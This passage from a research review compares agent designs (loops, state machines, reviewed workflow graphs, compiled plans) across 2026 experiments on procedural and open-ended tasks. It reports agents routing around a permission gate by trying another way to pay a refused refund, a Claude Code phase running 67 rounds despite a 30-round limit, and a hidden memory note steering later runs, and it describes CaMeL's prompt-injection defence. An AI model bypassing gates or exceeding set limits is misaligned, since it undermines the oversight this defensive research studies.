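Valente also lists Codex as a model-driven "while" loop, with the same control structure as Ark and OpenCode. Valente copied the entries for Codex and OpenCode from Rombaut, so this listing isn't independent evidence for that reading.

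The studies can all be right if they describe different layers of the program. At the outer layer, Codex manages a session. Other software submits operations, such as a new user request, and reads back events as the work proceeds. Wei counts a project as a state machine if explicit states control how it moves between phases of execution, and lists Codex's pair of queues, one for submissions and one for events, as the project's key innovation. Rombaut also notes that Codex handles events at two levels, unlike the simpler loops in the study.

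Within a turn, Codex is an agent loop. It follows the cycle that Bolin described, and no state table determines whether it searches files or runs a test next.

"State machine" could also refer to how Rust, the language Codex is written in, compiles code. The Rust compiler turns each asynchronous function (one that can pause while it waits) into a small state machine that remembers where to resume. A program can therefore contain many state machines unrelated to the order in which an agent does its task. This may be partly why Barbaste and colleagues call Codex a state machine but still group it with the loops.

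Predictability depends most on the layer that chooses the next action. Suppose the shop's software has the states "waiting for customer", "working" and "closed", and an agent loop runs during "working". The software is a state machine, but the model could still issue a refund before asking for approval. If the states are instead "checking", "awaiting approval" and "refunding", and the refund tool works only in "refunding", the state machine controls the order that the compliance officer cares about.

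Wei's rule is to classify each project by the pattern that governs its execution. Under that rule, Codex and Hermes should both count as loops. Moving them would barely change the loops' 60% share, but it would leave only three of the listed state machines, including AutoResearchClaw, which Wei elsewhere calls a hybrid. The high controllability rating for state machines would then depend on even fewer projects than the low rating for graphs.

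The disagreement also shows why a high kappa is not enough. If Wei's two reviewers both looked at Codex's outer layer, they could agree perfectly that it is a state machine, but a reader still would not learn what controls the next tool call.

### From a design to its effects

Reading the code can show that a design exists and what it permits. One real agent with both staged tools and a model-driven loop proves that the combination can be built. A careful sample can also show how common a design is. But a feature in the code may not be active. Hermes contains a rule that stops the agent after eight identical failures, but Barbaste and colleagues found that the rule is off by default. A survey that recorded only whether the rule existed would misrepresent how Hermes normally runs.

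It is much harder to show that a design causes better results. Barbaste and colleagues observe that more sophisticated loops don't predict higher benchmark scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the roughly 100-line mini-SWE-agent solved at least 74%, while the much larger OpenHands solved 77.6%. A simple loop can therefore do well, but the two agents used different models, and a better model could have made up for a weaker design.

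Rombaut avoids comparing success rates for this reason. Even one agent may use several models. Codex uses a separate model to judge the risk of tool calls, and SWE-agent can switch models between attempts. Some design choices also tend to occur together. Agents whose software controls the order of steps often have special code search tools, so a higher success rate could come from those tools rather than the fixed order.

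Rombaut suggests keeping the model and tools the same and changing one part of the design at a time. Researchers could test Wei's observation about failure loops by giving one model the same tasks in a graph and in a state machine, with equal retry limits. They would need to define a failure loop before the runs and have the loops counted by people who don't know which design produced each record.

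## Experiments on tasks with a written procedure

Many tasks have a written procedure, such as the shop's returns policy. A developer can give one model the whole procedure and let it track which step it is on, or turn the procedure into a workflow graph and have software lead the model through it step by step. Two experiments in 2026 compared these options with the model held fixed, as Rombaut recommends, and reached opposite conclusions.

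### The whole flowchart in the prompt

Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, wrote flowcharts for three kinds of customer conversation: booking travel, troubleshooting Zoom, and processing insurance claims. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the entire flowchart as text and was called once per turn. In the other, LangGraph ran the same model node by node. Each prompt held only the current node's instructions, and a further model call picked the branch at every decision point. Claude Sonnet also played the customer, without seeing the flowchart.

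The team ran 200 conversations per condition in each domain. A Claude Sonnet judge scored them from 1 to 5 on five criteria: following the procedure to an end, using the customer's details correctly, staying consistent, handling changes and sounding natural. A conversation failed if it scored 3 or lower on the first criterion.

| Measure | Design | Travel (14 nodes) | Zoom (14 nodes) | Insurance (55 nodes) |
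|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | Prompt | 11.5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| | LangGraph | 24% | 9% | 17% |
| Model calls per conversation | Prompt | 8.7 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| | LangGraph | 10.8 | 9.4 | 17.3 |
| Tokens per conversation | Prompt | 27,687 | 21,429 | 68,132 |
| | LangGraph | 17,645 | 12,517 | 42,876 |
| Cost per conversation | Prompt | $0.103 | $0.076 | $0.223 |
| | LangGraph | $0.077 | $0.054 | $0.174 |

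The prompt version had the higher average score in all 15 comparisons, five in each domain. LangGraph made more calls but cost 22–29% less because it did not resend the whole flowchart with each one.

A Claude judge may prefer Claude's writing when no template constrains it, so the team had GPT-4.1 score every conversation again. Eleven of the 15 comparisons still favoured the prompt, and none favoured LangGraph. The difference in naturalness almost disappeared, but the prompt kept its lead on task success, accuracy and consistency in all three domains.

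The exact failure rates are less certain. GPT-4.1 gave LangGraph's travel conversations an average of 4.69 for task success. That average means at most about 16% of them can have scored 3 or lower, whereas the Claude judge found 24%.

Dennis and colleagues argue that a model loses track of a conversation when it sees one node at a time, but their examples are weak evidence for this. In one, a Zoom user's microphone doesn't work, and both agents suggest checking the computer's microphone permission. The simulated customer in the prompt condition finds the permission off and fixes the problem. The one in the LangGraph condition replies that the permission is already on, and the conversation continues without a solution. The outcomes differed because the simulator generated a different fault in each conversation. These chance differences should mostly even out over 200 conversations, so the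 scores can still be valid even though this example doesn't explain them.

### A reviewed graph with a coordinator

*STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built at the bank BMO. The team used Claude Opus 4.8 to help turn each written policy into a graph. People reviewed each graph, and the team froze it before the tests. Each node contains the part of the policy needed for its task, a few tools and a form for the result. A coordinator written in ordinary code checks each result, saves facts to a shared memory and moves to a permitted next node. The baseline was a single agent with the same underlying model and the complete policy.

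The tests covered five workflows. Three came from public benchmarks and involved investigating abuse of a referral scheme, customer service in retail, and customer service in telecoms. The other two came from the bank: Smart Dispute, which handles disputed card payments, and a check for fraudulent payslips. Testing four models on each public workflow and three on each of the bank's gave 18 comparisons. These tasks required tools, unlike the conversations in Dennis and colleagues' experiment.

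Each case ran three times. The main measure was Pass^3, the share of cases that an agent completed correctly in all three runs.

| Workflow | Size of graph | Gain in Pass^3 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Referral abuse | 6 steps in sequence | 7.5–16.0 |
| Retail | 5 nodes, 1 decision | 10.0–45.0 |
| Telecom | 13 nodes, 2 decisions | 30.0–60.0 |
| Smart Dispute | 26 nodes, 9 decisions | 42.0–66.0 |
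| Payslip fraud | 25 nodes, 5 decisions | 35.3–64.7 |

STAGE outperformed the baseline in all 18 comparisons, generally by more on the larger graphs. It usually cost more than the baseline, whereas the LangGraph system had cost less than the system it was compared with. With Claude Haiku 4.5, STAGE cost 5.3 to 14 times as much as the baseline, partly because each node writes out its findings and evidence and the coordinator repeats steps whose results it rejects. With Gemma 4, it cost between 23% less and 34% more. These figures exclude the work of building and reviewing the graphs, which the team did not measure.

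### Removing one part at a time

Luo and colleagues also ran two ablations, which are tests that remove one feature and keep the rest. The first put the complete policy in every node instead of only the relevant part. The second let the model jump between any two nodes, even if the graph did not connect them. The table gives Pass^3 for each version.

| Workflow and model | One agent | Full policy in every node | Jumps to any node | Complete STAGE |
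|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | 32.5% | 70.0% | 45.0% | 92.5% |
| Telecom, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 72.5% |
| Smart Dispute, GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.0% | 64.0% | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| Smart Dispute, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0% | 16.0% | 34.0% | 90.0% |

Putting the full policy in every node lowered scores by 22.5 to 74 points, and allowing free jumping lowered them by 12 to 56. The smallest drop is only six of 50 cases, but most are too large to attribute to chance. With Haiku, either change left the graph about as unreliable as a single agent. A developer who designs a good graph but pastes the whole policy into every node may therefore gain nothing from the graph.

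The model's judgement affects the route even in the complete version of STAGE, so the jumping result doesn't show that code alone should choose the route. For example, if a refund node could return "damage confirmed" or "damage unclear", the model would decide which, and the coordinator would follow the matching edge. In the LangGraph system, a separate model call chose among the edges leaving the node. Both systems therefore used the model's judgement to select a branch, but only from the permitted ones. The ablation removed that limit, so its result can't explain why the LangGraph system, which kept the limit, did badly.

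*COVENANT* (Wang, Zheng and Wei, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a controller that moves through a graph and checks each step. On 85 cases, an agent with the instructions in its prompt succeeded 40.0% of the time. The success rate was 42.4% when software let the model choose only among actions whose preconditions held, 70.6% when the controller moved through the graph itself, and 74.1% when it also checked each step. The team used two versions of its software for these tests, so the exact differences are uncertain.

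Agents performed better with the complete COVENANT system than without it in all 25 pairings of five agents with five models, each run once on 120 cases. Average success rose from 43.2% to 73.1%. COVENANT also included code that corrected tool inputs for particular benchmarks, which may account for part of the gain.

### The prompts held different things

The two single agents received different kinds of instructions. Dennis and colleagues gave theirs the flowchart, with numbered steps and a list of routes at every decision. Luo and colleagues gave theirs the policy and gave only STAGE the reviewed graph. Some of STAGE's advantage may therefore come from having a clearer procedure rather than from following it node by node.

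*Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects by giving models the same banking rules in three forms: the benchmark's original prose, a pseudo-code program, and the same program shown one part at a time. The table shows the share of 125 tasks that each model passed, for four of the six models tested.

| Model | Original prose | Whole program | One part at a time |
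|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 85.6% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.6% | 68.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 75.2% | 48.8% |

For DeepSeek, rewriting the rules added 16 points and showing them in parts added another 6.4, so most of the benefit did not require running the program step by step. Most of the benefit came from tasks where the agent should refuse a request. DeepSeek's score on these tasks rose from 68.6% to 100%. The program included details that the prose lacked, such as how to verify each condition. But adding those details to the prose raised the score only to 76.8%, so the way they were organised mattered too.

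Other evidence suggests that a clearer text isn't always enough. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTIC, a tool that turns a written procedure into steps and declares which earlier results each step reads. The paper compares ARTIC with the original text and with a clearer rewrite on 488 cases from 11 workflows. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 62% of the cases with the original, 66% with the rewrite and 85% with ARTIC. Qwen3-235B solved 60%, 76% and 85%. The rewrite was a new document, not a text version of ARTIC's graph. None of these experiments tested a single agent with a reviewed graph like STAGE's in its prompt.

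### Stronger and weaker models

Dennis and colleagues suggest that weaker models may need the structure that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not need. STAGE's tests used cheap models, including Luna, which OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes as the fast, affordable member of a series whose flagship is Sol. But Luna is nine months newer than the version of Sonnet that Dennis and colleagues used, so it may not be the weaker model.

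In Yu and colleagues' experiments, seeing one part of the program at a time helped the two strong models and hurt the two weakest, which also doesn't fit a simple rule that weak models need more structure. Across seven domains, DeepSeek passed 58 tasks only with the partial view and 19 only with the whole program. Qwen2.5-7B, which the team tested on six of those domains, passed 59 only with the partial view and 237 only with the whole program.

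The weak models may have needed a system that enforced the procedure as well as showing it. GPT-4o-mini often kept making checks after it had finished the requested action. Yu and colleagues' software records these extra steps but doesn't block them, whereas a coordinator like STAGE's could have ended the run. The extra checks would not explain all of the harm, because GPT-4o-mini still scores 11.2 points lower than with the whole program when every run that reached the right result counts as a pass, whatever the sequence of calls.

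It is unclear whether the strongest models would benefit from a graph. On the Telecom benchmark, Luo and colleagues' single agents succeeded in 46–61% of runs, but a 2025 forum comment by tedsanders put the best scores of the time at up to 97%, which would leave little room for a graph to help. COVENANT's gains, however, did not shrink as models improved. GLM-5.2 had the highest average success without COVENANT, 47.3%, and also gained the most from it, 34.3 points. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026.

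### Memory between steps

Dennis and colleagues' LangGraph system kept the conversation so far, the current node and some statistics, but no separate record of what was settled. In one insurance conversation, the agent returned to an earlier phase and asked again for details the customer had already given.

STAGE stores such details, for example a confirmed policy number, as named entries and gives each node a copy. Yu and colleagues' software also saves the result of every finished check. To test whether the rest of the procedure needs to stay visible, Yu and colleagues showed DeepSeek the current part first and the whole program below it. Across seven domains, DeepSeek passed 88.2% of tasks with the plain program, 91.0% with this arrangement and 92.9% when it saw only the current part.

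Hiding the rest of the procedure therefore need not fragment a model's reasoning, as long as the software carries forward what earlier steps established. This may be the best single explanation for the opposite results, but it remains untested. Luo and colleagues did not test STAGE without its shared memory, and Dennis and colleagues did not add a shared memory to LangGraph.

### Outcomes and procedures

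An agent can reach the right result without following the procedure. For example, the shop's agent may refund the correct amount for a kettle, €60, without first reading the returns policy, as the procedure requires.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments on long Smart Dispute cases, the single agents reached the right outcome without a forbidden action in 72–77% of runs, but never completed every required operation. STAGE completed the full procedure in 70–91% of runs. The bank wrote the list of required operations and can't publish it, so outsiders can't check whether each one was necessary. The list and STAGE's graph come from the same policy, which may favour STAGE.

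Dennis and colleagues' judge scored conversations on whether they progressed through the main stages to a clear end. This criterion could reward a smooth conversation that skipped a check, although nobody has shown that the prompt version skipped more checks than LangGraph. The scoring method can't explain the whole disagreement, because STAGE won even when scored only on outcomes.

Tools may matter more. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gave customer-service agents a score of zero for any missing, extra or misplaced tool call. When everything went smoothly, GPT-4o scored 0.871 with the whole procedure in its prompt and 0.873 when software guided it through the procedure one node at a time. Software guidance raised the score from 0.511 to 0.857 when a tool failed, and from 0.309 to 0.530 when the customer left out necessary information. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models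 may recover better on their own. But Dennis and colleagues' agents had no tools that could fail, so their experiment left out a situation where a graph might have helped.

### One run or several

Dennis and colleagues ran each scenario once per condition, but the failure rates they measured limit what share of scenarios would fail at least once in three runs. That share would equal the single-run failure rate if the same scenarios failed every time, and it would be highest if every scenario were equally likely to fail.

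| Domain | Prompt, at least one failure in three | LangGraph, at least one failure in three |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 11.5–31% | 24–56% |
| Zoom | 0.5–1.5% | 9–25% |
| Insurance | 5–14% | 17–43% |

If the measured rates are accurate, repeating the experiment could reverse the result only for travel, where the ranges overlap. STAGE also led in single runs in all 18 comparisons, so its lead is not due to the choice of Pass^3.

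Repeated runs show inconsistency that an average success rate can hide. On 25 medical cases, Xu and colleagues' compiled procedure succeeded in about 88% of single runs, compared with about 51% for the original text. The compiled version was correct in all ten runs for about 72% of cases, compared with about 16% for the text. The ten-run figures matter more for a shop that handles the same kind of refund every day.

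### Good graphs and bad ones

A poor workflow graph can perform worse than the plain-text procedure. Xu and colleagues gave the same 11 procedures to three tools that generate workflows automatically. When GLM-4.7-Flash ran the workflows, the average was 0% for MASFactory, 32% for Chat2Workflow and 85% for ARTIC, compared with 62% for the plain text. One of the tools often failed to produce a workflow that could run. Someone who had tested only MASFactory or Chat2Workflow would have concluded that graphs reduce performance.

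Even ARTIC hurt performance on one procedure, warehouse inspection, where Qwen3-235B solved 80% of cases from the plain text and 50% from the compiled version. COVENANT did worst on airline bookings, where average success fell by 4 points. One task required the agent to cancel every booking that met a condition, but the graph did not represent the repetition, so the agent often cancelled one booking and stopped. Performance on that task fell in 24 of the 25 pairings.

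Dennis and colleagues' graph may have a fault of this kind. The travel node "assess" includes an instruction to present options once the model has the required details, but the graph also has a separate node for presenting options. When the graph is run node by node, the model may present them twice. A model given the whole flowchart can skip the repeated step. The system also used one call to write the reply and another to choose the branch, and the two could disagree. For example, the reply might offer three holidays while the routing call treats the travel dates as missing. In STAGE, the same result completes the task and determines the next edge.

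*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a later study by members of the same team, adds to these doubts. It ran the travel procedure with a much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, and a different program directing it from node to node. Of those conversations, 4.5% failed, compared with 24% for LangGraph and Sonnet. The small model's average task score was lower, 3.93 against 4.17, because it seldom did very well. Still, if node-by-node control itself caused the failures, it is hard to see why the stronger model would fail about five times as often.

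### An experiment that would decide

Yu and colleagues' design comes closest to a fair test, because it separates the wording of a procedure from how a model sees it. Their software doesn't enforce the order of steps, however. A decisive experiment would take procedures with reviewed graphs and run four versions of each:

- One agent has the original policy in its prompt.
- One agent has the reviewed graph in its prompt, written out as text.
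- A coordinator runs the graph node by node and passes on only the conversation.
- A coordinator runs the graph node by node and also keeps a shared memory.

All four would need the same tools, result checks and number of retries, since STAGE's coordinator could repeat a bad step. The researchers should use both a cheap model and one of the strongest available, make some tools fail, and run every case several times. They should score outcomes and required operations separately. Different people should write the graphs and the list of operations, and a second team should draw its own graph for each procedure to show how much the results depend on how the graph is drawn.

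If the graph in the prompt did as well as the coordinator with shared memory, STAGE's advantage would come mainly from a clearer procedure, and the shop could just rewrite its policy. If the graph in the prompt fell behind only with the cheap model, model strength would be the better explanation. If the coordinator did much worse without shared memory than with it, memory would explain much of the disagreement. None of these results would show what happens when a model writes its own plan during a run.

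### Procedures trained into the model

Training can also put a procedure into a model's weights. In the later Dennis study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote thousands of sample conversations that followed paths through each flowchart, and the team trained small models on them. Each trained model received only a short instruction, such as "You are a helpful travel booking assistant".

According to the study, this made conversations 128 to 462 times cheaper than the prompt version with Sonnet. The lower figure assumes that a travel conversation with Sonnet costs $0.133. The April experiment gave a cost of $0.103, which would reduce that figure to about 99.

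The trained models with 8 billion parameters achieved 87–98% of the prompt version's average scores, but the difference in failures was bigger. The trained model failed 22 of 200 Zoom conversations, while Sonnet with the flowchart failed one. On insurance, the trained model had 18 failures and Sonnet had 10. The 3-billion-parameter travel model had 11 failures, fewer than Sonnet's 23.

The team has to retrain the model whenever a procedure changes, which it estimates takes 30 to 50 minutes on eight H200 GPUs or three to four hours on a single older A100. This is much slower than editing a sentence in a prompt, which takes seconds, but fast enough for a returns policy that changes a few times a year.

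Training the procedure into the model reduces control more than flexibility. The shop's compliance officer could read the flowchart and the training conversations, but the running system would contain no procedure to inspect and no record of which step the model was on. If the shop lowered its approval limit from €100 to €50 and retrained the model, the officer could check that it had learned the new limit only with sample refunds. To guarantee the limit, the shop would have to enforce it in the refund tool.

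## Experiments on plans the model writes itself and on open-ended tasks

When a procedure already exists, people can draw and review a graph before any case arrives. Many tasks have no procedure, so the model has to write its own plan or choose each step based on the result of the last one. Experiments on both approaches report large gains. Some systems finish sooner, some use fewer tokens, and some get more tasks right.

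### How software runs a plan that a model wrote

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe a system in which a model writes a plan and ordinary software runs it. The model returns a list of tool calls. Each entry names the steps that must come before it and shows where its inputs come from. For a refund, the plan might look like this:

```
A  look_up_order(order number in the customer's email)
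B  read_policy()
C  ask_staff(amount = price found by A)       after A and B
D  issue_refund(amount = price found by A)    after C
```

The software starts A and B together because neither depends on another step. The price isn't available yet when the model writes the plan, so the model records only which field of A's result will contain it. Once A finishes, the software fills in €180.

If a step takes an input from another step, the software adds the dependency even if the model forgot to list it, which keeps C from running before A. The model must list the link from C to D itself, because that link carries no data and the software does not add it. KAIJU also lets a step start once every step before it has reached a final status, which can be failure. Read literally, this rule would allow the refund after the approval step had failed, whereas Graph Harness requires the earlier steps to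 succeed.

KAIJU revises the plan as results arrive. In Reflect mode, a model reviews the results after each wave of parallel steps and can continue, stop or add steps. In nReflect mode, the model reviews results after a set number of steps finish, and in Orchestrator mode it reviews every result. If a step fails, another model call can change its inputs, choose a different tool or skip it.

Before each tool call, a gate written in ordinary code makes three checks. The tool must be on the permitted list. Its impact rating, such as 0 for reading or 2 for deleting, must not exceed the limit set by the person or program starting the task. An outside service must also approve this particular use. The shop's service could refuse any refund above €100 that lacks a signature.

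When the gate refuses a step, it reports only the failure to the model, not the reason. This makes the rules harder to probe, but the repair call then handles a forbidden refund like a broken tool and may try another way to pay it. The gate checks those attempts too, so the shop would lose time rather than money as long as its rules cover every payment tool.

### Time

Guerin and Guerin timed 40 queries in each KAIJU mode and in a ReAct loop that could request several tools at once. The table gives the mean time in seconds for ten queries of each type.

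| Query type | Loop | nReflect | Reflect | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Targeted | 11.3 | 6.3 | 14.9 | 17.8 |
| Complex | 28.9 | 9.5 | 18.9 | 33.5 |
| Computational | 43.7 | 25.2 | 30.7 | 45.5 |

On complex queries, nReflect took a third as long as the loop. Orchestrator was slower than the loop on every type of query, even though it also ran steps in parallel. The time saved therefore depends heavily on how often the system calls a model to review results.

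The loop used GPT-4.1 for every call, while KAIJU used it for planning and the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini for reviews. Some of KAIJU's speed may come from the smaller model.

Planning in advance may also have contributed less than the design suggests. In one example, KAIJU finished a security check of a computer in 41.8 seconds, compared with 64.5 for the loop, but its planner wrote only one step. Three reviews added the rest in batches, so KAIJU behaved much like a loop that acts in batches on that task.

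The loop was sometimes faster because it answered without finishing its search. When asked for the current distance from the Moon to the Sun, it hit a search limit and answered from memory after 3.6 seconds, while KAIJU ran both of its planned searches and took 6.1 seconds. But KAIJU has no built-in way to stop and ask the user a question, so a shop agent that needs a clearer photo would have to find another way to decide or report that it could not finish.

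### Accuracy

Guerin and Guerin's evidence on accuracy is much weaker. On 127 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires research and tools, KAIJU's Reflect mode answered 20 correctly and the loop answered 16, a difference that could easily be chance. On the computational queries, KAIJU finished all ten and the loop finished eight, but Guerin and Guerin report how long the answers were, not whether they were right.

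*Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Task-Decoupled Planning (TDP), which works through a graph of sub-goals one at a time. For each sub-goal, the model sees only the results that sub-goal depends on and the actions taken for it so far. If something goes wrong, the model replans only that sub-goal. After each batch of sub-goals, another model call can revise the unfinished part of the graph.

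The team compared TDP to a ReAct loop, a plan fixed at the start, and Plan-and-Act, which plans first and replans after feedback. HotpotQA questions require evidence from several documents, and ScienceWorld is a text-based environment that responds to each action. Each cell gives the score with DeepSeek-V3.2, then with GPT-4o.

| Method | HotpotQA, % correct | ScienceWorld, mean score out of 100 |
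|---|---|---|
| Loop | 72 / 73 | 58.3 / 50.6 |
| Fixed plan | 55 / 61 | 39.3 / 38.8 |
| Plan-and-Act | 57 / 48 | 45.4 / 49.7 |
| TDP | 73 / 69 | 56.2 / 53.2 |

TDP scored higher than the other two planning methods every time, but beat the loop in only two of the four comparisons. Li and colleagues also report the share of delivered answers that were correct, which was 85.9% for TDP and 73.5% for the loop on HotpotQA with DeepSeek. Together with the scores, these figures imply that TDP answered 85% of the questions and the loop 98%. TDP was right about as often as the loop, but when it failed, it was more likely to give no answer than a wrong one. A shop might well prefer that, since staff can take over an unfinished case.

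On TravelPlanner, which tests trip planning, TDP with DeepSeek met 32.5% of the hard constraints and the loop met 15.0%. Only 0.83% of TDP's plans (1 in 120) met every requirement, and none of the loop's did.

*PlanCompiler* (Harikumar, 2026) reports a much larger gain, though its comparison is not with a loop. A model chooses from 25 ready-made components, such as "read a CSV file" or "filter rows", and fills in their settings. Software makes seven checks on the plan, including whether each component produces the type of data the next one needs. It then assembles the components into a program that runs without further model calls.

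On 300 data-processing tasks, Harikumar compared PlanCompiler with models that wrote the whole program themselves. A task counted as a success only if all three runs passed. PlanCompiler, with GPT-4o-mini as its planner, succeeded on 278 tasks (92.7%), GPT-4.1 on 202 (67.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 187 (62.3%).

Some of this difference comes from a naming rule. Many tasks involve counting the rows in each group, and the benchmark requires the result column to be named "count". PlanCompiler's counting component always uses that name. GPT-4.1 had no access to the component list and often used names like "total" or "frequency", which caused about 45% of its 98 failures. PlanCompiler had 13 failures of the same kind, because the planner sometimes bypassed the counting component and wrote its own database query. If all these tasks counted as successes, PlanCompiler would score 97% and GPT-4.1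 about 82%, and PlanCompiler's lead would shrink from 25 points to about 15.

The comparison also leaves out agents that can run their code and fix it. Every task was a single chain of steps, and the software replaced the model's links between components with a simple sequence if they were faulty. PlanCompiler's results therefore support fixed, tested components more than they support graphs.

Routine, a 2025 system for business tasks, has a larger reported gain than PlanCompiler. It places a structured script between the model's plan and the software that runs it, and Wei cites it as raising the accuracy of multi-step tool calls from 41% to 96%. *Empowering Real-World* (2025), a survey of industry agents, attributes Routine's stability to its clear structures and instructions. If that is right, some of the 55-point gain may come from clearer instructions, as some of the gain did when Yu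 and colleagues rewrote banking rules as a program.

### Tokens and cost

A loop resends its growing context at every turn. If the initial context has c tokens and each result adds k, turn i sends about c + ik tokens, and the total over n turns grows with n². Guerin and Guerin estimate about 63,000 tokens for seven tool calls and 250,000 for 18. If a model reviews each result separately, as in Orchestrator mode, the total grows in proportion to n. These token totals are calculated, and the reported test results cover time and calls but not tokens.

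The monetary cost grows more slowly because providers charge less for repeated text. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives list prices for Claude Opus 5 at which a token read from the cache costs a tenth as much as a new input token.

Li and colleagues report that TDP used up to 82% fewer tokens, and Wei cites this figure to support giving each step its own context. But Li and colleagues' chart of token use compares TDP with Plan-and-Act, which scored lower than the loop in all four comparisons above. The chart does not show that TDP needs fewer tokens than a loop.

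PlanCompiler's results show why token use and cost should be measured separately. It used more tokens than GPT-4.1 in every group of tasks, mainly because its prompt lists all the components. Yet the whole test cost $0.36, compared with $2.14 for GPT-4.1, because PlanCompiler uses GPT-4o-mini, a much cheaper model. Harikumar argues that a cheap model can do well here because its job is restricted. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't include a comparison in which GPT-4o-mini writes programs freely. PlanCompiler was slower than GPT-4.1, averaging 9.4 seconds per task against 5.1.

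### Plans that data cannot change

If a model revises its plan after reading outside text, that text may influence what the model does next. CaMeL, a 2025 defence from Google DeepMind, prevents this by separating control flow (which steps run and in what order) from data flow (the information that passes between them). According to Guerin and Guerin, untrusted input cannot influence the program's execution.

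In the shop, a system built on this principle would first use instructions the shop trusts to set the sequence of lookup, approval and refund. The customer's email could then supply an order number, but it could not remove the approval step.

Guerin and Guerin report that CaMeL achieves provable guarantees on 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted data. Comparing the same agent with and without CaMeL would show how much the defence reduces the agent's success rate. The remaining 23% doesn't measure this reduction, because an unrestricted agent would also fail some tasks.

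Li and colleagues did not test CaMeL, but their results suggest how much a fixed plan can lower performance. On HotpotQA and ScienceWorld, the plan fixed at the start scored 12 to 19 points below the loop. A plan with branches for likely results should lose fewer points, but it would still fail on surprises such as the neighbour who received the coffee machine.

KAIJU, by contrast, lets untrusted text change the plan, because its reviews read tool results and can add steps. The gate limits what the changed plan may do. Guerin and Guerin consider the two approaches compatible. Their experiments measure speed and accuracy, but not how well the gate protects a user.

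### Repairing research code

In some tasks, the steps become clear only as the work proceeds. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026) inserted errors into the code of five published studies to create 130 repair tasks. A repair counted only if the code reproduced the original results.

In the fixed workflow, software ran the broken script and sent the script and error log to the model, which returned a corrected version. This cycle could repeat up to five times. The fullest prompt also included the published paper and supporting scripts. In the agent versions, OpenCode and Claude Code ran the same model, Qwen3-Coder, in a loop. The model could open and edit any project file and run code for up to 20 minutes.

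| Type of error | Fixed workflow, fullest prompt | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as a wrong file path | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Intermediate, such as missing variables | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Structural, such as missing functions | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

In Shah and colleagues' table, OpenCode's advantage over the fixed workflow falls from 28.6 points on simple errors to 15.0 on structural ones, and Claude Code's falls from 43.4 to 27.9. These results contradict their conclusion that agents gain most on complex failures.

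This pattern suggests that access to the project mattered a lot. A model that can list a folder can find the right path immediately, while one that sees only a script may have to guess. The fixed workflow could have included a step that listed the files, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from letting the model choose its own steps.

The two agents also differed by 13 to 15 points with the same model. On structural errors, this gap is almost as large as OpenCode's lead over the fixed workflow. Knowing that a system is a loop therefore doesn't help much in predicting how well it will perform.

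### Translating a physics program

Dhruv and colleagues compared a loop with a more elaborate multi-agent workflow on a much longer job, translating a particle physics program from Fortran to C++. In the loop, one agent translated files and another reviewed the work, for at most five cycles. In the workflow, several agents translated files in parallel and one agent combined and tested the results. People wrote the specification and approved finished groups of files.

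A translated file had to pass two tests. The software first changed the file deliberately and confirmed that a benchmark result also changed, which showed that the benchmark used the file. It then checked that the translation without this change reproduced the original result. The first test guards against checks that pass without testing the work, like the one that accepted an empty ledger.

| Design and model | Runs | Files finished | Minutes | Cost per file |
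|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent workflow in Claude Code, Opus 5 | 1 | 15 | 69 | $2.91 |
| Loop in Claude Code, Opus 5, with a note from an earlier run | 1 | 15 | 69 | $1.18 |
| Loop in Claude Code, Opus 5, without the note | 1 | 13 | 82 | $1.88 |
| Loop in CodeScribe, Opus 5 | 3 | 12–15 | 38–43 | $0.95–1.07 |
| Loop in CodeScribe, Sonnet 5 | 2 | 3 | 34–35 | $1.94–2.09 |

In the closest comparison, the loop and the multi-agent workflow finished the same 15 files in the same time, but the loop cost about 40% as much. Dhruv and colleagues explain that the workflow cost more because every parallel agent had to read the same background material, which was long compared with the files.

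The 40% figure comes from one run of each design. Both runs used a note that Claude Code had saved during an earlier run, and the note led them to skip a difficult folder. Without the note, the loop cost 65% as much per file as the multi-agent run, but it also worked on files from that folder. No multi-agent run used Opus 5 in every role without the note, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

The note also shows how a loop can become hard to audit. It was stored in a user's private settings, outside the project's records, and influenced three later runs before the researchers noticed. Someone reading only the project's records would have seen that the agents avoided a folder, but not why.

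CodeScribe, the team's own software, enforced its limits in code, while the Claude Code loop stated them only in its prompt. No CodeScribe phase exceeded its limit, but one Claude Code phase ran for 67 rounds despite a limit of 30. With Opus 5, CodeScribe was also cheaper and faster than the Claude Code loop. But Sonnet 5 repeatedly ran into CodeScribe's restrictions on shell commands and spent much of its budget on retries. Strict limits can therefore be expensive with a model that handles them badly.

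Although the agents worked in a loop, ordinary software largely determined the order of their work. A program ranked the files that were ready for translation, and in all 14 runs in the study the finished files came from the same three folders.

### Changing the loop or what surrounds it

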